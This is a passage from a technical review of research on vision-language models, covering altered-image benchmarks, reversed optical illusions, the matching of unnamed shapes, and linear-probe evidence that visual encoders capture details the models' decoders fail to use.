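| Car and shoe logos | For example, a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
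| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | Half edited to reverse the answer | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The models made no mistakes on a set of 66 unaltered pictures, but their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered set. The illusions raise that average because they are yes/no questions and half of them are in their original form. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

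To check that people could count the legs, Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers for a limited time. Volunteers who had two seconds answered correctly for 93.75% of the altered animals. Those who had a fifth of a second were right only half the time, and 34% of their answers were the usual number of legs. So people also fall back on what they know when they get only a glimpse, but they rarely do so when they have two seconds. Unlike the models, the volunteers chose from a list of answers, which may have helped them a little. The study has no human scores for the other six topics.

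### Warnings, examples and tools

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised the average by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. The researchers also showed the models each altered animal next to the original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models detected a difference only 11.8% of the time.

As a stronger hint, the researchers showed a four-legged and a five-legged animal with correct labels before each question about an animal, and warned that the next one had an unusual number of legs. o4-mini then gave the usual number only 13% of the time, down from 97%. But it was right only 8.3% of the time, and in nearly four fifths of cases it gave some other wrong number. The warning had largely overcome o4-mini's prior knowledge without enabling it to count the legs.

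GPT-4.1's score rose from 9.5% to 60.8% with the same hint. But 68 of the 91 animals are mammals with five legs, the same number as in the labelled example. A model that relied on the hint and always answered "five" would score 75% without using the image, so GPT-4.1's improvement is weak evidence that it counted the legs.

Tools that let o4-mini crop and enlarge images raised its score from 23.2% to 25.1% on the same pictures. It used them on only about 30% of the questions. It answered 51.6% of those correctly, but it chose when to use the tools, so those questions may have been easier. On the animals, it scored only 8.3% even when it used the tools.

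Models trained to point at what they count did far better on the animals. Moondream, with only two billion parameters, got 74.4% right. Molmo's largest version got 90.1% right when it pointed, and 48.9% across all its answers. This kind of model can therefore count the legs on five-legged animals, and a small one can outscore a much larger one if it was trained to locate each leg.

### How much the language prior contributes

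Removing or changing the background more than doubled average accuracy, from 17.1% to 38.1%, and more than halved the share of familiar answers. For the animal images, this meant cropping to the legs. Cropping also enlarges the legs, but tripling the width of the whole image improved accuracy by only about three points, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Cropping also removes the cues that the legs belong to a puma, which may make the model less likely to answer "four".

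Vo and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing the question while keeping the picture the same. When they named the subject, for example by writing "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle", the average score for two models fell from 18.4% to 13.7%. On chess pieces, o4-mini's score fell from 44.1% to 15.6%, and its share of familiar answers rose from 54% to 84%. Without the game's name, o4-mini could extract enough from the picture to count many of the pieces correctly, so the added errors were utilization failures caused by the wording of the question.

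Vo and colleagues also trained linear probes on the smallest version of LLaVA-OneVision. A probe on the vision encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy, and a probe on the decoder's last layer did so with 89.1% accuracy. But the model itself scored 49.7% and called almost every five-legged animal four-legged. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

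The control experiment complicates this conclusion. With pictures of four or five plain rectangles, the probe on the encoder reached 99.4% and the model 65.5%. There is no usual number of rectangles to remember, so the model was already failing to use counts that its encoder had captured, and knowledge about animals made this worse. The animal probe may also have detected traces of editing instead of the number of legs, because the generator had edited the five-legged animals to add a leg. The rectangle pictures don't have this problem. Experiments that change a model's vectors can test where in the decoder the count is lost.

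If the decoder's knowledge contributes to these errors, models with larger decoders might make more of them, and they did in the two open families the researchers compared. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the 7-billion version, and was also slightly less accurate. The difference between the two Pixtral models was similar.

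### Illusions with the answer reversed

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs of the same size look like different sizes to people because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Many models correctly answer that the discs are the same size, but they may have either compared the discs or recognized a famous picture and recalled its explanation.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested this with 27 classic illusions. They edited each picture so that the correct answer changed, for example by making one disc really larger. They also made control versions of the original and edited pictures without the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion. For every picture they asked two opposite questions, such as whether the discs were the same and whether they were different, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right. These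 are the results for five of their 15 models, in percent:

| Model | Original illusion | Reversed illusion | Original control | Changed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 17.8 | 91.7 | 23.8 |

A single average over original and reversed illusions would hide most of this. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48%, but GPT-5 almost always kept its answer after the edit, while Haiku did about equally well on both versions.

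In the controls, GPT-5 noticed about half of the changes between plain shapes, but it noticed almost none when the familiar illusion pattern surrounded them. This 48-point difference is good evidence that recognizing the illusion affected its answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed most changes even between plain shapes and did almost as badly on them as on the reversed illusions, so memory of famous illusions can explain only a small part of its errors.

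Sun and colleagues argue from such contrasts that language priors are not the single cause. They divide each model's drop in accuracy on the illusions by its drop on the controls:

$$R=\frac{|\text{original illusion}-\text{reversed illusion}|}{|\text{original control}-\text{changed control}|}.$$

(Their version adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) For GPT-5 this is $87.3/44.3\approx 1.97$, which they interpret as memory overriding vision. For Claude Opus 4.1 it is $40.4/39.8\approx 1.01$, which they interpret as competition between the two. But the ratio only compares two drops, and the table shows that the surrounding shapes lowered Opus's accuracy by about 21 points on both versions. If Opus had mainly recalled that the discs are equal, the shapes should have helped it with the originals. Clutter that makes the discs harder to compare would explain its scores at least as well.

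On illusions of size, an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised GPT-5's accuracy on reversed pictures by 64 points but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence of a visual ability that memory had been suppressing. However, both changes could also come from GPT-5 switching its usual answer from "same" to "different". The full instruction told models to rely on direct visual perception, and a person who followed it might well say that the discs in the original look different.

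The researchers also drew alignment marks or measuring grids on the pictures, which should make real size differences easier to detect. For 13 of the 15 models, the marks raised accuracy on the originals and lowered it on the reversed versions. Explanations of illusions often include such lines to show that two things are equal, so the marks may have made the models more likely to give the familiar answer.

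Sun and colleagues measured how strong a change had to be for people to detect it about 95% of the time, and report that many models kept giving the old answer well beyond that strength. Their scale of strength is hard to interpret because GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the changes became stronger, when larger differences should be easier to see. The comparison between illusions and controls doesn't depend on this scale, so it is more reliable.

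### Matching things that have no name

Prior knowledge misleads a model when a familiar thing has changed. When a thing is unfamiliar, the model may have no such knowledge, but it may also lack a word for it that would help. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models solve many visual tasks by putting what is in the picture into words and then comparing the words.

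In the researchers' tests, the first of two images has a point or object marked "REF", and the model must find its match among four options in the second. For photographs of objects, the researchers sorted the marked points by hand into those with common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. For drawings, they compared ten common shapes with computer-generated squiggles. For faces, they compared celebrities the model could name with invented people, using the same image generator to make pictures of both.

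They scored each model on immediate answers and on answers after written reasoning. They also bypassed the model's answer by taking the decoder's vectors for the marked region and choosing the option with the most similar vectors. Here are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent, where guessing would give 25%:

| Items to match | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Vector comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
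| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The vector comparison uses whichever decoder layer worked best, so its score is slightly inflated, but a gap of 29 points on squiggles is too large to come from that choice alone. The decoder had the information to match many squiggles that the model got wrong. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which is from a different model family, had an even larger gap. Its vectors scored 89.3%, while the better of its two kinds of answer scored 42.9%.

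Reasoning in words made Qwen3-VL-8B almost 20 points worse on squiggles. A response from the 2-billion-parameter version shows how this can happen. It described the reference squiggle as a tangled mass of lines with a "roof-like" structure on top, found the same roof in option B, and confidently chose it, but the match was option D. The description sounds careful, but it didn't contain enough detail to identify the squiggle. For a photograph of a car, the same model placed two of the options at the top of the rear window, although one was at the bottom, which left it no good way to choose between them.

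The difference between named and unnamed items has other possible causes. A star and a circle are easier to tell apart than two squiggles, with or without names. Models were probably trained on many photographs of the celebrities, which could improve their visual features for those faces as well as teach them the names. The vector comparison is also less accurate for unnamed items, so part of the difficulty arises before the model generates any text. On faces, the vector comparison's advantage over Qwen3-VL-8B's answers is about the same for known and unknown people (7.6 and 8.4 points), which gives little support to the idea that the missing name prevents the model from using its visual features.

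The study did not test people on these tasks. Psychologists have long known that people match photographs of familiar faces more reliably than photographs of strangers, so a drop in performance on unknown faces would not by itself show that models differ from people. People might also find complicated squiggles hard.

### Teaching names and teaching comparison

If a missing name is the obstacle, giving the squiggles names should help. Shahgir and colleagues taught two small models names for ten squiggles, using tasks with a single picture, such as "What is this shape called?" They then gave the models the original matching task. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on the matching task itself with 1,000 pairs of images, and tested them on squiggles that had not appeared in training. Immediate answers were correct this often, in percent:

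| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings as names ("0QK2Z2") | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People's names ("John") | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary nouns ("brick") | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| The matching task | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Names clearly became useful to Qwen3-VL-2B. Its reasoning no longer mentioned roofs and instead identified both the reference and option D as bricks. However, learning names also gave the models practice at telling the squiggles apart, since one of the tasks was to pick which of two shapes in a picture had a given name. Comparing the vectors also worked better after this training. A control group with the same practice but no names would show how much the names contributed.

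Training on the task itself, without names for the new squiggles, worked better. The improvement also carried over to mazes, which neither model had seen in this training. On mazes of medium complexity, Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 28.6% to 90.5% and Gemma 3 from 31.9% to 99.3%. The models could not have learned labels for these mazes, so they must have learned something more general about comparing shapes.

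The researchers also looked for internal labels using the logit lens, a method that shows which words a model's intermediate vectors make most likely. In Gemma 3, the vectors for a star gave "triangle" and "pointed" in some layers and "star" in a later one. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the words for different squiggles were less distinct after training on the matching task than after learning ordinary nouns, although the model matched the squiggles more accurately. This fits Shahgir and colleagues' view that names are one way to solve the task, but not the only one.

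The improvement was smaller outside drawings. After the same training on squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B's score on unknown faces rose from 41.1% to 60.4%. Its score on object parts rose by 15.7 points for named parts but only 5.7 points for unnamed ones. Skill at comparing drawings therefore helped least with unnamed parts in photographs, where the researchers had argued that models need it most.

### The same grid in symbols and squares

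The squiggles are unfamiliar as well as nameless. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, used shapes that every model can name. He drew fifteen 15-by-15 grids in two ways. One version marked each filled cell with a "#" and each empty cell with a dot. The other showed filled cells as black squares and empty cells as white ones, without grid lines. Models had to copy the pattern as text without using code.

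The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of cells marked as filled that really are) and recall (the share of filled cells that the model found):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.4% on symbols but had an F1 of 29.6% on squares, with a precision of 34.5% and a recall of 25.9%. ChatGPT 5.2 fell from 84.0% on symbols to 39.2% on squares, and Gemini 3 Thinking from 62.8% to 28.7%.

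On squares, all three models had a lower F1 than a model that marked every cell as filled. About 27% of all cells were filled, so that model would have a precision of 27%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 42%. A model that left every grid blank would classify 73% of cells correctly, and none of the three did noticeably better than that.

Still, the models were not guessing on every grid. On the five emptiest grids, Gemini averaged an F1 of 68% with squares, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 30% for Claude. On fuller grids, Gemini repeated the same L-shaped pieces whatever the picture showed. Claude marked too few cells overall, and ChatGPT marked far too many on the fullest grids.

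Levental suggests that models behave as if they had an accurate route for recognizing text and a much less precise one for everything else. But the symbol and square versions also differ in other ways. Dots mark every empty cell in the symbol version, while in the square version the model has to judge how many cells a stretch of white covers. Adding grid lines removes most of this difference and raised Claude's score only to 32.6%, but Levental did not try this with the other models. The answer also had to be written in dots and "#" signs, which models could copy from the symbol version but had to translate from the squares.

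He tested each model through its company's website, mostly with one run per condition, and reported the better of two runs for Gemini. He argues that any hidden processing of the images would affect both versions equally. This is plausible for compression, but if a website extracted text from images before passing them to the model, only the version with symbols would benefit. He reports no human score. People could certainly copy the grid with lines, but they might make many mistakes on one with large black areas and no lines to count.

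### Words, reading or rare pictures

The result with squares is hard to explain if models mainly lack names, because "black square" is as ordinary a name as "star", and neither "." nor "#" stands for an interesting concept. Heavy training on reading text explains this result better. Documents and computer code give a model a lot of practice at reproducing characters in their exact order, but very little at reproducing the positions of black squares. This training would also help explain why models in BlindTest counted rows and columns much better when the cells contained words.

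The language prior is the natural explanation for the errors about the five-legged puma, because nearly all the wrong answers about the altered animals gave the usual number of legs. Practice at reading doesn't explain these errors. But the prior is a poor explanation for o4-mini's failure to count legs after a warning, or for Qwen2.5-VL-72B's failure to notice differences between plain shapes.

All these pictures are also unusual, but the rarity of the task seems to matter more than the rarity of the pictures. Having seen few such pictures in training could explain why models make errors, but not why 94% of answers about the altered animals were the usual number. The models trained to point also didn't need many examples of five-legged animals to count their legs. Captions and ordinary questions seldom require a model to compare two shapes it can't name, and a thousand examples of that task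 were enough to teach two small models to do it with shapes they had never seen.

Newer models may have closed some of these gaps. GPT-5, the best general-purpose model in Vo and colleagues' tests, scored 30.7% overall and 84.7% on chess pieces, but only 4.8% on animals. Shahgir and colleagues tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest models. Levental tested leading models of early 2026, which their developers have since replaced. Rasheed and colleagues' pooled scores from September 2026 don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would count the puma's fifth leg.

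## What probes recover from the visual features

A model's answer that a five-legged puma has four legs doesn't show whether the vision encoder captured the fifth. Researchers mainly test this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Much of the evidence that models encode details they fail to use comes from probes, so that evidence depends on how researchers train the probes and what a high score means.

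### How to train and test a probe

Suppose we want to know whether an encoder captures which way a dog is facing. We collect several thousand photographs of dogs, label each one "left" or "right", and run them through the encoder without changing its weights. The encoder returns hundreds of patch vectors for each photograph, and many studies average these into a single vector $x$. The probe then calculates

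$$p(\text{left}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each coordinate of $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on most of the photographs so that the probabilities fit the labels. A second set of photographs helps to choose settings, such as how long to train. The probe's score is its accuracy on a third set, which played no part in training.

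Researchers use a weighted sum because it can compute very little by itself. If the probe is right about new photographs, $x$ must already have contained the dog's direction in a form that needs almost no further processing. A failure is harder to interpret because the visual features may lack the direction, they may contain it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or averaging them may have removed it. In the earlier two-patch example, averaging made the dog and its mirror image identical.

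Researchers can train separate probes on the encoder's output, the projector's output and the decoder's layers. If the encoder and projector probes succeed but the model still answers incorrectly, the decoder seems to be failing to use the information it receives.

### Touching circles and crossing lines

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes for two of their BlindTest tasks, which ask whether two circles overlap or touch and how often two line plots cross. They generated 11,100 new pictures of circles, with 1,110 set aside for the final test, and 6,300 of lines, with 945 set aside. They chose two very small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion, reasoning that larger models probably encode whatever small ones do.

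The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time on the encoders' output and at least 99.58% of the time after the projector. For the line plots, the first figure means at most five mistakes in 945 pictures. The complete models scored only 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing gives 33%, and 73% and 84% on the circles. At least in these two models, the information reached the decoder, but the answers were still often wrong.

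The researchers also trained probes on only some of the distances between the circles. A probe trained on circles that overlapped or missed each other by 5% of the diameter was also right about every pair with a 25% overlap or gap. But a probe trained on the 25% overlaps and gaps did poorly on the 5% ones.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues take this as a sign that hard examples produce a more robust probe and that their probes did not overfit. It also suggests that the encoder represents contact between shapes in a way that is hard to find from easy examples. When the circles are far apart or overlap a lot, many weighted sums of the coordinates will separate the two groups, and nothing in training favours one that also works for tiny gaps. Such a sum exists, but finding it takes labelled examples of near misses. A decoder that learned from ordinary captions and questions has probably seen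 few of these, so it may have much the same problem as the probe that failed.

### Comparing vectors without training a probe

A trained probe always leaves some doubt about how much it learned from its own examples. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this doubt by reading answers directly from the encoder's vectors, with no training for five of their six tasks. They then asked complete vision-language models the same questions in words.

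Three tasks have the same format as Shahgir and colleagues' matching tests, with a reference point in one picture and four lettered options in the other. Depending on the task, the correct option marks the same part of a similar object, a part with the same function, or the same spot in another view of the scene. For the direct readout, the researchers compared the encoder's patch vectors at the marked points and chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to the reference.

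In a fourth task, three or four pictures show objects from different angles, and one object differs from the rest. The readout chose the picture whose embedding was on average least similar to the others. The fifth task is to decide which of two paintings better matches the style of a third. The readout compared which visual features tend to occur together in each painting, regardless of where they occur. The sixth task is to decide which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. Only this task needed a trained component, a network that predicts depth from the encoder's vectors.

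Fu and colleagues tested four encoders, each joined to the language model Vicuna. These are the results for two of them, in percent:

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2, readout | DINOv2, full model | CLIP, readout | CLIP, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of a similar object | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Part with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Same spot in another view | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
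| Odd object out | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |
| Same painting style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Closer object | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |

Every full model scored lower than the readout of its own encoder on every task. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap ranged from 15 points for matching parts of similar objects to 45 points for matching views of a scene. (The study reports depth as the smallest drop, at 21.7 points, but its results include smaller ones.) DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any. *Eyes Wide Shut?* had reported a similar result, in which LLaVA with DINOv2 features alone scored below chance on pairs that DINOv2 separates clearly.

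The models hardly used the pictures. When the researchers replaced each picture with a blank one, no model lost more than ten percentage points on any task, and several scored higher. Models scored about 60% on depth with blank pictures, probably because of the language prior, since the question names both objects. Some scores are well below chance, which suggests that some responses didn't name a valid option or that the models favored the wrong letters.

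The encoders also have weaknesses, however. On parts with the same function, CLIP's readout was only a few points above chance, and SigLIP's, at 24.8%, was no better than chance. A better decoder might therefore have found little useful information in either encoder's features. Fu and colleagues also note that people consistently outperform vision models at judging three-dimensional shape, which the odd-object task tests.

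The comparison also favors the readout. For the matching tasks, the researchers gave the readout the exact positions of the marked points, whereas the model first had to find the small letters and circles in the picture. The gap between them therefore includes failures to locate the points as well as failures to compare them. The models also received the pictures joined into one, but this doesn't fully explain their low scores, because three models that accept several pictures separately still scored only 32% to 43% on the odd-object task.

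### Where the visual information goes unused

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap, including that the projector or the decoder's layers degrade the visual information. To check this, they repeated the readouts on the visual tokens after the projector and at each layer of the decoder, for the three matching tasks and painting style. Accuracy generally held up throughout. The largest changes came at the last layer, where DINOv2's readouts for function and style fell sharply. They suggest that the last layer has to prepare the next word and no longer has to preserve the visual information.

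Another possible cause was the wording of the questions. To test this, the researchers put one, five or ten extra vectors in front of the question and trained them on 1,000 examples of the task, with the rest of the model frozen. This method searches automatically for the best instruction, including ones no person could write. Accuracy improved slightly, and the gains leveled off after one to five vectors.

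The remaining possible weakness was the decoder's ability to use the visual features it receives. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder, projector and decoder separately on each task. On most tasks, tuning the decoder improved accuracy more than tuning either of the other two. Before tuning, the decoder's attention did not consistently focus on the marked points at any layer, but afterwards it focused on them more. Accuracy improved less on the odd-object task, perhaps because the training pictures were simpler than the test pictures.

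They also checked whether tuning reduced the models' preference for certain letters, using the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones:

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\left|p_i-q_i\right|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of questions that the model answers with option $i$, and $q_i$ is the share for which option $i$ is correct. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters and the model always says "A", the distance is 0.75. For matching views of a scene, it fell from 0.494 to 0.121 after tuning the decoder, but only to 0.364 after tuning the projector, and it didn't fall at all after tuning the encoder. Four of the other five tasks showed the same order, with the decoder best. This is weaker evidence than accuracy, since a model that picks letters at random also has a distance near zero.

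The fine-tuning results make a representation failure unlikely to be the main cause on most of these tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how widespread the decoder's problem is. As Fu and colleagues describe the four models, only the projector had been trained on images and the decoder was an unmodified chat model, so it is not surprising that the decoder used visual tokens badly and benefited most from training. In LLaVA-1.5 and nearly all later models, the decoder is trained on images too. The researchers found a similar gap in three models of that kind, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, but they ran the more detailed tests on the four simpler models.

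### Dog breeds, counts and positions

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes at three points: after the encoder, after the projector and on the decoder's output. They used photographs of common objects, dog breeds and bird species, along with computer-generated scenes for counting from one to four and for positions (above, below, left or right). Here are the results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, in percent:

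| Task | Guessing | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Decoder probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 6.6 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting | 25.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Positions | 25.0 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Counting fits the pattern in the BlindTest probes. A probe can easily extract the count until the visual tokens enter the decoder, but by the decoder's output, the count is about as hard for a probe to recover as it is for the model to state. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP show how much the decoder's training matters. Both had an encoder probe score of 96.6% for counting, but BLIP-2, which was not trained on instructions, answered only 25% of the questions correctly, the same as guessing, while its instruction-trained successor, InstructBLIP,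 answered 82% correctly.

The gap for breeds and species is much larger, partly because the probe has an advantage. It learns from labeled examples which vectors go with which breed, while the model has to connect what it encodes with a name that may rarely have appeared next to a picture in its training data. A person who can easily tell two terriers apart but has never learned their names would fail this test too. Chandhok and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models learn a good deal about such categories from text, so they attribute the gap to the training that connects the vision encoder to the language model. Only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerned dog breeds. Increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder probe stayed near 91%.

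For positions, the model's answers instead beat the encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about arrangement, as *Eyes Wide Shut?* had argued, and that the decoder makes up for some of the loss. But the decoder gets its information about the picture only from the encoder. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, scored only 25.6% on these questions without pictures, so it couldn't have inferred the answers from the text. LLaVA-1.5 is right 63% of the time, and its larger version 74%, so the encoder's patch vectors must contain more information about positions than the probe, which scored 50%, recovered.

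The encoder probes for all the models in the study scored between 47.0% and 50.5%, probably because they were trained only on the picture and didn't receive the question. If a scene shows a dog to the left of a chair, the correct answer is "left" when the question is about the dog and "right" when it is about the chair. If questions can start from either object, the best a probe can do is identify that the objects are side by side and not one above the other, then choose between the two remaining answers at random, which would make it right half the time. Averaging the patch vectors could also have removed information about positions.

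This fits Li and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen CLIP encoder, distinguished left from right in nearly all of their staged photographs. The position results are therefore poor evidence that the encoder fails to represent position, although Chandhok and colleagues present them as an exception to their main finding. The results also do not show that the encoder represents position well, since LLaVA-NeXT answered correctly only 37.6% of the time.

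### What share of errors are utilization failures?

All these studies compare average accuracies, which don't show how many of a model's errors occurred even though it had encoded the relevant information. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the share of such errors on questions about an object's color, material or shape. They used 6,074 photographs of crowded scenes with labelled objects and tested two open models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL.

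The VELens probe examines the visual tokens inside the decoder. For a question about a yellow car, it takes the tokens for the patches that show the car and uses the logit lens to rank the model's whole vocabulary for each token. A token's score is the share of competing color words that rank below "yellow", so it is 0.8 if "yellow" ranks above eight of ten other colors. VELens combines these scores into one number for each layer. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as in an ordinary probe, then uses the numbers from all the layers to decide whether the evidence for "yellow" is present.

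A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. The researchers got the best results by using attention for this step, and they count evidence as present only if both probes detect it. They measured the combination's performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the attribute scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The combination scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

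They then applied the probes to the questions each model had answered incorrectly. The probes detected evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. By this estimate, most errors are utilization failures.

### Allowing for the probe's own mistakes

An imperfect probe may detect evidence that isn't there or miss evidence that is. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derived upper and lower bounds on the true share. Let $\mu$ be the share of errors for which the model encoded the needed evidence, and let $d$ be the share for which the probe detects it. The probe has some rate $a$ of detecting evidence that is really there, and some rate $b$ of correctly reporting nothing when it is missing. Then

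$$d=\mu a+(1-\mu)(1-b).$$

Since the last term can't be negative, $d$ is at least $\mu a$, so $\mu$ is at most $d/a$. Similarly, the share of errors with no detection, $1-d$, is at least $(1-\mu)b$, so $\mu$ is at least $1-(1-d)/b$.

Nobody can measure $a$ and $b$ directly, because nobody knows which errors really had the evidence. As substitutes, the researchers altered the pictures without changing the correct answers. They made the object stand out by blurring its surroundings and recorded how often the probe detected the evidence ($d_+$). They also made the object harder to see by adding noise to it, and recorded how often the probe detected nothing ($n_-$). The theorem is

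$$1-\frac{1-d}{n_-}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{d}{d_+}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probe detects evidence in 70% of errors. It detects nothing in 80% of cases after the researchers blur or otherwise degrade the object, and it detects evidence in 90% after they highlight the object. The share of errors that are utilization failures would then be at least $1-0.30/0.80=0.625$ and at most $0.70/0.90\approx 0.78$.

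The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound is less useful because blurring the surroundings barely changed the probe's results. Adding noise to the object had a clear effect, as it should if the probe responds to the object's appearance. Among LLaVA's original errors, detection fell from 86.5% with no noise to 10.4% with 90% noise. The researchers used 30% noise for the bound.

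The bounds hold only if the probe fails to find evidence at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it does after the researchers add noise. This assumption is cautious in one respect, because 30% noise leaves some of the object's color visible. But noise also makes the object harder to recognize. If the model has encoded that something is a fire engine but not what color it is, its vectors may still favor "red" by association, and the probe would report evidence. Noise that hides the fire engine removes this association along with the color. The probe could then fail to find evidence more often after noise than in real cases of missing color, which would make the lower bound too high.

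This problem would change the conclusion for LLaVA only if utilization failures were less than half of its errors. For that, $b$ would have to be below $0.156/0.5\approx 0.31$, meaning that the probe would detect evidence in more than two thirds of the cases where there was none. Such a high rate seems unlikely for a probe that otherwise separates present from absent attributes so well. For Qwen, a rate above 40% would be enough, so the conclusion is less secure.

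Veikherman and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by increasing the decoder's attention to the object. This fixed 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had detected evidence, and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, although some of the 12% must be lucky changes of answer or cases where the probe missed the evidence. Three quarters of the supposed utilization failures remained, so too little attention to the object is probably not the only reason models fail to use the evidence. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports accuracy gains in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models from a related method that highlights the relevant regions of the picture without further training.

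### Evidence from inside the decoder

VELens finds its evidence in the decoder's layers, so a positive result doesn't show that the encoder's output contained the color. By the middle of the decoder, the visual tokens have passed through many layers of a language model, which learned from text that fire engines are red and bananas are yellow. Some of the "visual" evidence may therefore come from the model recognizing an object and supplying its usual color. The question can't have influenced the result, because it comes after the visual tokens.

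In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three models with CLIP encoders to test whether the decoder enriches weak visual features. CLIP's features already contained semantic information that the decoder could use directly, but the decoder could also make up for deficiencies in them. Someone who probed only the decoder would attribute both the information from CLIP and the decoder's additions to the model's visual representation.

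Association makes the two kinds of failure hardest to tell apart when the true answer is also the expected one. If a banana is yellow and the model calls it green, the vectors may favor "yellow" whether or not the encoder captured the color. A blue banana would be a better test because association would then favor the wrong answer. Probes applied before the decoder avoid much of this problem. The BlindTest probes have a further advantage because prior knowledge can't predict whether two random lines cross.

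### Did the probe learn the task?

The BlindTest probe for circles was trained on 8,880 labelled pictures of the same kind as those in its test, while the complete model received a question in words and no examples. So part of the gap between the probe's 99% and the model's 73% comes from the probe's training on the task. Shahgir and colleagues showed how much such examples can help by training on squiggles.

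A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. Chandhok and colleagues included this control and explain that a probe should do well with real labels and badly with shuffled ones. The control detects some mistakes, such as a test set that overlaps with the training set. But if every picture gets its own random label, no classifier can predict the labels of new pictures, however much it can learn. A probe will therefore always do badly on this control in a properly run experiment, so the result reveals little about how much of the task the probe learned for itself.

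Other controls are more demanding, such as Koishigarina and colleagues' comparison with a bag-of-words encoder. Veikherman and colleagues trained VELens on all but one of the values of an attribute, for example on seven colors, and tested it on the eighth. VELens did better than the competing methods, so it had not merely memorized what each color looks like in the vectors. Fu and colleagues' readouts of matching points are the most convincing on this question, because cosine similarity has no parameters to train. Their success shows that information can be readily available in an encoder without any training on the task.

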